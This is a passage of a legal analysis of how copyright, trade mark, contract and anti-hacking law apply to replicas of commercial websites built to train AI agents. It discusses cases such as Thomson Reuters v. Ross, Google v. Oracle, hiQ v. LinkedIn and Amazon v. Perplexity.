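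Garg's confidence may be premature. Names and logos mostly fall under trade mark law, but United's notice was about copyright, and removing a logo leaves the copied buttons and menus in place. A takedown notice is only an accusation, though, and no court ruled on this one. Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the same reporters that the companies "are shooting first and asking questions later." She said training on such copies could violate copyright, but that the courts may eventually permit it.

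United had sued over its website's design before. A Canadian professor named Cooperstock ran Untied.com, which collected complaints about the airline, and the ABA Journal reported that United sued him in Canada for copyright and trade mark infringement. The court ruled in United's favour, according to *United Airlines Wins Lawsuit Against untied.com* (Klint, 2017). The travel blog Point Me to the Plane reports that United was concerned about passengers who saw its logos and its old colour scheme and layout on the site. The case shows that United is willing to sue over the look of a page, but it offers little guidance on training, because a private replica used by AI agents wouldn't confuse passengers.

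### What copyright covers, part by part

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. US law also excludes systems, processes and methods of operation, however original they are. A website contains many protected and unprotected elements, so a court has to separate them.

| Part of an airline's site | US copyright protection | What a replica usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Programs on the server | Strong for the code, none for what it does | New code |
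| Code sent to the browser | The same | New code in a rebuilt site, the original code in a recording |
| Fares, times and seat numbers | None for individual facts | Copied or invented data |
| Descriptions, articles and reviews | Strong, except for short phrases such as "Continue" | Copied or generated text |
| Photographs | Strong | The originals, substitutes or none |
| Icons | Strong for a distinctive drawing, very little for a plain magnifying glass | Copies or similar icons |
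| Layout | Weak, mostly against near-identical copies | A close imitation |
| Menu structure | Disputed, and often none | A close imitation |
| Sequence of steps | None, though a patent may cover it | The same steps |

The leading case on rewritten code is *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. An Altai employee had put code from his former employer, Computer Associates, into an Altai program. When Altai found out, it had programmers who had never seen that code rewrite the affected parts. Altai was liable for the first version but not for the rewritten one. The court compared the structure of the two companies' programs only after setting aside everything that was dictated by efficiency or by outside requirements such as compatibility, or that was already in the public domain.

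The server side of a replica carries even less copyright risk than Altai's second version, because the builder has never had access to the airline's code. The code that runs in the browser is riskier. *WebHarbor*'s coding agents inspect the finished structure of each page before writing their own templates, so they don't work in isolation as Altai's programmers did. Their risk depends largely on whether they write new code or copy the site's. Kar and colleagues' recordings keep the site's own code and run it.

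In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), the appeals court in Boston held that copyright did not cover the menu tree of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, because the menu tree was a method of operation, like the buttons on a video recorder. Borland had copied the names and order of all 469 menu commands into its own spreadsheet program, but none of the code, so that Lotus users could switch without relearning anything. The Supreme Court split 4–4 the following year, which left the ruling in place but set no precedent for the rest of the country.

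On this reasoning, United can't stop anyone from using "Book", "Check in" and "My trips" in that order. It is less certain whether copyright protects a shop's catalogue of several thousand product categories. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* covers a 2025 ruling on the legal database Westlaw. The judge found that Westlaw's Key Number system, a detailed scheme for classifying points of law, was original enough for copyright. The difference may be that people operate a program through its menus, while a classification scheme records somebody's view of how to divide a subject. Amazon's list of departments is partly a menu and partly a classification scheme.

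The best-known ruling on layout is *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994). Apple had licensed many of the disputed desktop features to Microsoft, and there were only a few sensible ways to show the rest, such as overlapping windows. The appeals court in San Francisco therefore held that Apple could win only if the two works were virtually identical. That standard protected Microsoft, which had designed its own desktop, but it offers much less protection to replica builders because they intend their copies to be virtually identical to the original.

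Photographs are the clearest risk, and someone other than the website's owner may sue. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Copyright’s Big Year* (2026) describes *Romanova v. Amilus*, in which a photographer had licensed a portrait to National Geographic and a news site used it without permission. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence because nothing in the record justified the copying. Many of the pictures on a travel site belong to hotels, agencies or individual hosts, so even a builder with United's permission might need separate permission to use a photograph of a beach.

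European law reaches similar results by different reasoning. In *BSA* (C-393/09, 2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that a graphical interface is not protected as part of a computer program but can be a work in its own right if it is its author's own intellectual creation. Features dictated by their technical function do not meet this test. In *SAS Institute* (C-406/10, 2012), a competitor had studied how SAS's statistical software behaved and written a program that did the same things. The court held that copyright in a program does not cover its functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. It added that copying from the SAS manual could still infringe copyright, so filling a replica's help pages with the original's text could too.

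The EU has no general fair use defence. A 2019 directive allows copying for text and data mining, but owners can opt out unless the copying is for scientific research. Mining means automated analysis, and it is doubtful whether that includes building a working copy of an online shop for agents to practise in.

### The four factors for a replica used only in training

Suppose a company builds a replica of an airline's site with new code, the airline's layout and 1,000 of its photographs. It keeps the replica private and uses it only to train an agent. In the United States, the company would argue fair use, which courts decide by weighing four factors. It would need this defence only for the parts that copyright protects, which are the photographs, any copied prose and possibly the layout.

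The closest appeals ruling is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, Ross hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 training memos, using Westlaw's headnotes (editors' short summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. Ross's users never saw a headnote, much as an airline's customers would never see the replica. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains how the court treated each fair use factor.

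**Purpose and character.** Courts look at whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. Ross's use was commercial and, in the court's view, "minimally transformative, at best", because Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. The court accepted that copying whole works to build a search tool can be transformative if the tool has a different function from the original, and noted that such a tool may even steer people towards the original. This helps the builder of the airline replica, because United uses its pages to sell tickets, while the builder uses them to teach an agent that then buys tickets from United. Copying Salesforce to train an agent that competes with Salesforce's own AI agents looks more like what Ross did.

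**Nature of the work.** Factual and functional works get less protection than creative ones. A booking form is mostly functional, so it gets less protection than a commissioned photograph. This factor favoured Ross, but Ross still lost the case.

**Amount used.** The court found that Ross took more than it needed, since the underlying court opinions were free to use. A builder can make a reasonable case for copying the date field and the seat map, because an agent can't practise using United's own menus anywhere else, but would struggle to justify copying a particular picture of Hawaii.

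**Effect on the market.** A replica of an airline's website sells no real tickets, so it takes no sales from the airline. But the Third Circuit also counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. AI labs already pay tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single replica, and the original website's owner could argue that it should have received some of that money.

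Counting a lost licence fee against fair use is circular, because the builder owes a fee only if the use is not fair. Two federal judges in California rejected claims for lost training licences on roughly this ground in 2025. According to National Law Review, it is an open question whether the Third Circuit's approach would extend to a highly transformative use, since Ross's use was barely transformative.

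### What each side would argue

A lawyer defending a replica builder would probably cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021) first. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which programmers use to call its functions, and wrote its own code to carry out those functions. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered the copied lines and held, 6–2, that copying them was fair use. Programmers already knew those commands, and Google took only what it needed to let them use their skills on a new platform. A replica builder likewise copies the part people interact with and writes its own code for everything behind it.

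The comparison is weaker on the amount copied. Google took 0.4% of the Java code in question, while a faithful replica reproduces most of what is visible on every page it covers. That material can include photographs, and Google copied nothing similar.

The lawyer would also cite the 2025 rulings on language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and highly transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had produced no meaningful evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books, though he thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal. An airline that can't point to any lost sales or licences would also have difficulty showing market harm.

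Commercial copying of entire works does not always defeat a fair use defence either. In April 2026, the court that later ruled against Ross decided *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES, Inc* (Restrepo, 2026), about a company that posted technical standards online after governments had made them law. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, the courts refused to order the company to stop while the case continued, because its fair use defence was likely to succeed. The public's need to read the law weighed heavily in the company's favour, and copying a checkout page serves no comparable need.

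United's lawyer would answer with *Ross*, especially its treatment of intermediate copying, which is copying done while making a product that doesn't appear in the product itself. Courts have allowed this when a company had to copy software to reach its unprotected functions. Ross could have used the free court opinions but chose the headnotes because that was less work, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

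Some of the research on replicas would help United. Kar and colleagues' results suggest that agents learn about as well from invented sites as from recordings of real ones. If so, copying a real site looks more like a convenience than a necessity. The builder could reply that an agent meant to work on United's site needs to train on United's menus, but no published experiment has tested this.

*Bartz* is also of limited help to builders, because Alsup judged each use of the books separately. He found that training was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. A replica also involves at least two uses, because somebody stores and perhaps sells a copy of the site, and a lab trains a model on what the agent sees there. The parallel is loose, since the pages of a public website are not pirated books, but a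 court could still approve the training and object to the stored copy.

Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists three ways in which *Ross* differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system generated nothing, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the owner. An airline replica would fall somewhere in between. Like the headnotes, the layout of a booking page isn't very creative, but the agent hardly competes with the airline. The agent runs on a generative model, though it mostly learns where to click from the replica. The Third Circuit distinguished Ross's system from models that can produce original expression, and it is unclear which group a model that produces clicks belongs to.

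The rulings also have different weight:

| Case | Result on fair use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Google v. Oracle* | Fair | Final decision of the Supreme Court |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Not fair | Upheld on appeal, with damages and other issues still to be tried |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training fair, pirated library not | Settled, with final approval |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training fair on the evidence presented | Trial court ruling, which does not bind other judges |

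*Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* (Schliep, 2026) reported in November that Ross had asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". The court refused on 2 December, according to *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal* (Moreno, 2026). Ross could still ask the Supreme Court to take the case. After the September ruling, National Law Review found no appeal pending in any federal appeals court on whether training a generative model infringes copyright.

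Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea. This criticism matters for interfaces because there are few ways to label, for example, a field for a departure date. A court that applies merger narrowly would let the owner control more of a page's wording and arrangement.

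### Sales, public demonstrations and licences

No court has ruled on a training replica, so the details of how a company uses its copy probably matter more than the general debate about AI and copyright. The rows below run roughly from the easiest position to defend to the hardest.

| What the company does | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Writes new code, uses its own photographs and keeps the replica private | Little protected material is left except possibly the layout |
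| Adds the original photographs | It now needs a reason for copying each one, and *Ross* shows that hiding them from customers isn't enough |
| Sells the replica to several labs | It earns money from the copy itself, and each sale makes another copy |
| Posts the replica on the public internet | Anyone can view or save the copied material, and the owner can easily find it |
| Copies a product whose owner already licenses a practice version | The owner can point to actual lost fees |

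Start-ups that post replicas as advertising therefore take a risk that a lab with an internal copy does not. United noticed FlyUnified when the replica was using the airline's name.

A lab that buys a replica from another company may still be liable for copyright infringement. In *Ross*, the contractor prepared the memos, but the court attributed the copying to Ross. National Law Review advises AI developers to demand proof of where material came from, licences, and a promise to cover legal costs. Such a promise helps only if the seller can pay, and most sellers of environments are very small.

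Records of where material came from can decide a copyright case. In its 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware reduced the infringement dispute to whether the questions in Ross's memos copied the headnotes or came from court opinions, which anyone may use. A builder who takes hotel descriptions from an openly licensed source should be able to prove where they came from, especially if they resemble the ones on the original site.

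For works registered in time, US law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss. If 1% of the 201,946 images in *WebHarbor*'s collection, about 2,000, were registered photographs and no defence applied, the minimum would be about $1.5 million. Even on those assumptions, the minimum may be lower, because the law treats all the parts of a compilation, such as a catalogue, as a single work.

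### How the research projects handle copied material

*WebHarbor* reports that its coding agents either download images from the original site or substitute similar ones from public sources. The collection holds about 16 gigabytes of images, and the team has publicly released its code and data. The team acknowledges that others may hold rights in the designs, trade marks and images. It says the replicas are for research and benchmarking, not for replicating the services commercially, and that anyone who reuses or redistributes the material should respect the applicable licences.

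The research purpose would help the team on the first fair-use factor, but releasing the files publicly weakens that argument because commercial labs can download them too. Asking later users to respect licences doesn't give the team a licence for the pictures it copied.

Xie and colleagues concede more, writing that the content, images, fonts and branding in their copies may be protected, and that public access to a page does not necessarily give anyone the right to reproduce, modify or redistribute it. They suggest that future releases could prioritise the construction system, the test methods and de-identified data, and decide how widely to distribute each copied site according to its licences. They also say that such a system should process only sites covered by authorisation, a public licence or a research agreement, which is a demanding rule for a builder who wants to copy Amazon, Gmail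 and United.

Leaving out the original material is legally safer but makes the replica less faithful. *CUA-GYM*'s copy of Amazon has generic scenery in place of the product photographs, so far fewer of its pictures need a justification under copyright law.

The fidelity scores could be used as evidence in a copyright case. Xie and colleagues' blind audit and saved records of each original are signs of careful research, but they would also make it much easier for the owner to prove that the builder had copied the page and how closely.

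## Trade marks, terms of service and access to the original

A builder that writes its own code and takes its own photographs can still be sued, even if it has copied nothing that copyright protects. United Airlines could claim that people mistake the replica for the airline's site, that the builder broke the terms it accepted when it opened an account, or that the builder accessed United's computers without permission.

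### When a copy could mislead someone

Trade mark law protects the names, logos and other signs that tell buyers who supplies a product. Trade dress extends this protection to a product's distinctive look, such as the shape of a bottle or, in principle, the design of a website. To win a trade dress claim in the United States, an airline would have to prove that:

- The look is distinctive, so people connect it with one company. In *Wal-Mart v. Samara Brothers* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a product's design is never distinctive by nature, so its owner must show that buyers have learned to make the connection.
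- The look is not functional. A federal appeals court rejected Apple's trade dress claims against Samsung in 2015 because the features Apple claimed, including the iPhone's rounded shape and grid of icons, were useful.
- The copy is likely to make people think that it comes from the airline or has its approval. Courts consider how similar the two are, how closely the products compete, how careful buyers are, and whether anyone was actually confused.

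United's logo is plainly distinctive and has no function on the page. A date field next to a search button is functional, so United can't claim it under trade mark law. The colours and arrangement fall in between, and United would have to prove that travellers recognise them as United's even without the name.

Trade mark confusion depends on who sees the copy. If a lab keeps a replica on its own computers, only its agents and engineers use it, and the engineers know it isn't United's website. A trade mark claim against such a copy would probably fail even if it shows the real logo. The claim would be stronger if a seller advertised the replica as an official United product.

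Owners of famous marks can also sue, without proving confusion, over uses that weaken a mark or harm its reputation, which is called dilution. Dilution law also applies poorly to a copy that the public never sees.

The public version of FlyUnified that carried United's name and logo was much riskier. A traveller who reached it through a search engine could have tried to book a ticket there. Good intentions would not have been a complete defence, because a company can infringe a trade mark without meaning to deceive anyone.

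Such a copy could also be mistaken for a phishing site, a fake page that tricks people into giving away passwords or card numbers. A 2005 California law forbids posing online as a business, without its approval, to get people to provide identifying information. The builder of a training replica doesn't want anyone's password, but a visitor may enter one anyway. Browsers and hosting companies may also block the page without first checking its purpose.

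Garg and colleagues' sites open with the user already logged in, so visitors have less reason to enter a password. A replica used to teach agents to log in needs a password form, so its builder should keep it off the public internet or put it behind an entry page that identifies it as a replica. A warning banner inside the replica would also help visitors but would change the page the agent practises on.

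### What the name Omnizon settles

AGI Inc lists each of its 11 copies beside the original. Amazon becomes Omnizon, Airbnb becomes Staynb, and LinkedIn becomes NetworkIn. Changing the names and leaving out the original logos removes the best evidence that a visitor would mistake a copy for the real site.

Names such as Omnizon don't rule out a trade mark claim entirely. Courts compare names by sound, appearance and meaning, and Omnizon keeps the end of "Amazon". An obvious joke isn't automatically safe. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), about a dog toy called Bad Spaniels, the Supreme Court held that a company that uses a parody of another's mark as a brand for its own goods gets no special free-speech protection from an infringement claim.

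The list itself is probably lawful, even though it names Amazon. In *New Kids on the Block v. News America* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and other western states (the Ninth Circuit) allowed companies to use a mark to refer to its owner's product, as long as they use only as much of the mark as they need and do not suggest that the owner sponsors them.

Renaming the site doesn't address the copyright complaint in United's notice either. It also doesn't change how the builder obtained the pages or the terms the builder accepted when opening an account.

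### What the terms forbid

Most commercial sites restrict automated visits in their terms of service, and business software suppliers often add further restrictions. The table gives examples from the long-standing terms of three companies whose products replica builders have copied.

| Company | Automated access | Copying, reverse engineering and competition |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The licence to use its services excludes "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" | It also excludes derivative use of the services or their contents |
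| Google, in its 2024 terms | Users may not use automated means that ignore instructions such as those in robots.txt | Users may not reverse engineer services to extract trade secrets, "except as allowed by applicable law" |
| Salesforce, in its standard customer agreement | Customers may use the service only within the agreed limits | Customers may not use it to "build a competitive product or service" or to copy its features, functions or graphics |

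Companies can revise these terms at any time, so a builder should save the version in force on the day it captures a site.

Salesforce's wording comes closest to forbidding a training replica outright. It also covers functions, which copyright doesn't protect. A builder could argue that a copy used only for training doesn't compete with Salesforce, but that wouldn't address the ban on copying features and graphics.

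A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. In September 2026, Amazon's file disallowed 99 named agents from the whole site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Robots.txt can't stop a program that ignores it, but ignoring it can be a breach of contract under Google's terms.

### When the terms bind a builder

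Terms of service bind only people who have agreed to them. A paying customer normally signs a contract or clicks a button to accept one. A visitor may never notice the link to the terms at the bottom of a page. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that such a link wasn't enough to bind a customer who had no actual knowledge of the terms.

A builder that reads the terms before copying a site is in a weaker position than that customer. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company collected data from a website every day and admitted that it knew the site's terms. The appeals court in New York held that the company had accepted the terms by continuing to collect the data. Southwest Airlines used similar reasoning in 2021, when a Texas court temporarily barred the travel agency Kiwi.com from scraping the airline's fares and selling its tickets in breach of its terms.

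Whether copying a site breaches its terms also depends on how they are worded. In 2024, a California judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public information while logged out. A builder could therefore be free to copy a site's public pages while logged out, but break a contract by signing in to copy the account page.

The dispute between SAS and its competitor World Programming is the closest warning for anyone replicating business software. The EU's Court of Justice allowed World Programming to copy how SAS's software worked, but the company had studied the software under a licence that restricted its use and barred reverse engineering. In 2017, a US appeals court upheld a judgment of about $79 million against World Programming for breaking the licence and deceiving SAS about its plans.

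The European court had taken a different view of the same kind of licence term. An EU directive lets a person with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, even if a contract forbids it. It's less clear whether this helps a builder studying Salesforce, because customers use that program over the internet and don't receive a copy.

### The argument that copyright overrides the contract

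US copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. A builder would argue that Congress left functions and facts free to copy, so a website owner can't use its terms of service to forbid copying them.

Courts disagree about how far a contract can restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings that it assumed copyright didn't protect. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only the people who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics site's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. It held that this was in substance a copyright claim.

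In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's original complaint against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control public posts whose copyright belonged to its users. Under that approach, Airbnb would have trouble using its terms to stop a replica builder from copying descriptions written by hosts.

The argument works best against a bare promise not to copy. It is weaker against promises not to share a password, open fake accounts or overload a server, because breaking those promises involves more than copying. A builder that signs Salesforce's agreement therefore can't rely on copyright law to release it from the terms.

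### Visiting the original to make the copy

A finished replica can run offline, but making one requires opening the live site. The system built by Xie and colleagues takes a "permitted access scope" as an input, along with the site's address and a budget, so before the system starts, someone has to decide what it may visit.

The main US law here is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. A website owner that loses at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can sue.

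In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that he hadn't violated the Act, because he had the right to open that database even though he misused what he found. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, can block access or contracts can too.

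The Ninth Circuit applied this idea to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). HiQ had collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The court held that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably isn't access "without authorization". It was ruling on a temporary order, so it did not settle the question. Its reasoning also doesn't extend to pages behind a login.

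Later in 2022, however, a district judge found that LinkedIn's terms prohibited hiQ's scraping and that hiQ had broken them by having contractors use fake accounts. The companies then ended the case with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A builder can therefore comply with the hacking law and still owe damages for breach of contract.

Accounts bring a further risk. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their logins with it. Continuing after a cease-and-desist letter then violates the Act. For a builder working in the Ninth Circuit's territory, these cases suggest the following:

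| How the builder gets in | Anti-hacking law | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Opens public pages without an account | Probably lawful | Depends on the wording and on whether the builder knew the terms |
| Uses its own account | Breaking the terms isn't enough by itself | The terms normally apply |
| Keeps using an account after the owner has told it to stop | Probably unlawful | The letter also makes it hard to deny knowing the terms |
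| Uses a customer's login | The customer's consent doesn't override the owner's refusal | The customer may be in breach too |

Bypassing a technical barrier can lead to a separate claim under the part of US copyright law that bans circumventing protections. Reddit has relied on that law against companies it accuses of scraping its posts through Google's search results. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reported in December that a New York judge had let most of the claims against one of them, Oxylabs, continue, even though the company is based in Lithuania and its service has legitimate uses. A research purpose might likewise not excuse a replica company that bypasses a CAPTCHA to capture a page.

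### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important case on using agents on live sites concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its optional assistant can shop for users. On 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025), writing for Amazon in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, demanded that Perplexity keep Comet's agents out of Amazon's store. Amazon sued four days later under the federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law.

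Amazon won a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI shopping bots from a district court on 9 March, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the ban about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) based the decision on how Perplexity's Comet browser works. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of that page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is the user's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers.

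The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Civil liberties groups had raised a related concern, and the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) warned that a broad reading of these laws would discourage journalism and research that depend on automated tools.

Smith kept the ruling narrow, leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law and what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service.

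In September the Ninth Circuit refused another request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, in which it accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

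At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a California federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity broke the law.

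The August ruling offers replica builders limited help, because Perplexity won on the ground that its customers were the ones using Amazon. When a start-up runs a coding agent on its own computers to capture Amazon's pages, the start-up itself is the user. The claim about Perplexity's employees is therefore closer to a builder's situation than the claims about its customers are.

### Permission to practise and permission to use

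A company that buys a replica of Amazon's store gets the right to use the seller's software. The seller can't grant rights over the real store, so the company's agent still needs a form of access that Amazon accepts or the law protects.

On 20 September 2026, shoppers who sent Meta's assistant Muse to Amazon saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns.

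Constantin adds that Amazon objected because Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords. Training Muse on a replica wouldn't resolve this dispute, because Amazon objects to what the agent does in the real store.

Search Engine Journal points out that the Conditions of Use are an agreement with the shopper, not with Meta, so the customer may face the consequences of breaking it, such as a closed account. A company that sells a shopping agent should tell its customers about that risk, even if it trained the agent entirely on private replicas.

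Conversely, United could let an agent book tickets on its website without letting the agent's developer copy the site for training.

### Official practice versions

Some owners already provide safe places to practise, mainly so that other companies can test software that connects to theirs:

- Salesforce offers free developer accounts, and sells sandboxes that copy a customer's own configuration.
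- ServiceNow gives developers free personal instances of its product. Its own researchers created WorkArena, which makes ServiceNow the clearest example of an owner supporting agents that practise on its real software.
- Stripe and PayPal provide test accounts in which developers can simulate payments without moving money.
- Shopify lets developers build test shops and place trial orders.

These versions avoid most of the problems of imitation, since the screens and rules come from the owner. The owner also keeps the software up to date. But permission to test an add-on doesn't necessarily cover running thousands of RL attempts or developing a competing agent. Free accounts usually limit storage and traffic, and the developer may be unable to restore the whole database between attempts. A lab would probably need a separate agreement that covers training, resets and the number of copies it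 can run.

No major airline or online shop appears to offer a public practice version of its whole consumer website for training agents. Site owners could earn licence fees from one and decide which agents may later use the real site. But Amazon sells its own agents, so it has less reason to help a competitor's agent learn to shop on its site.
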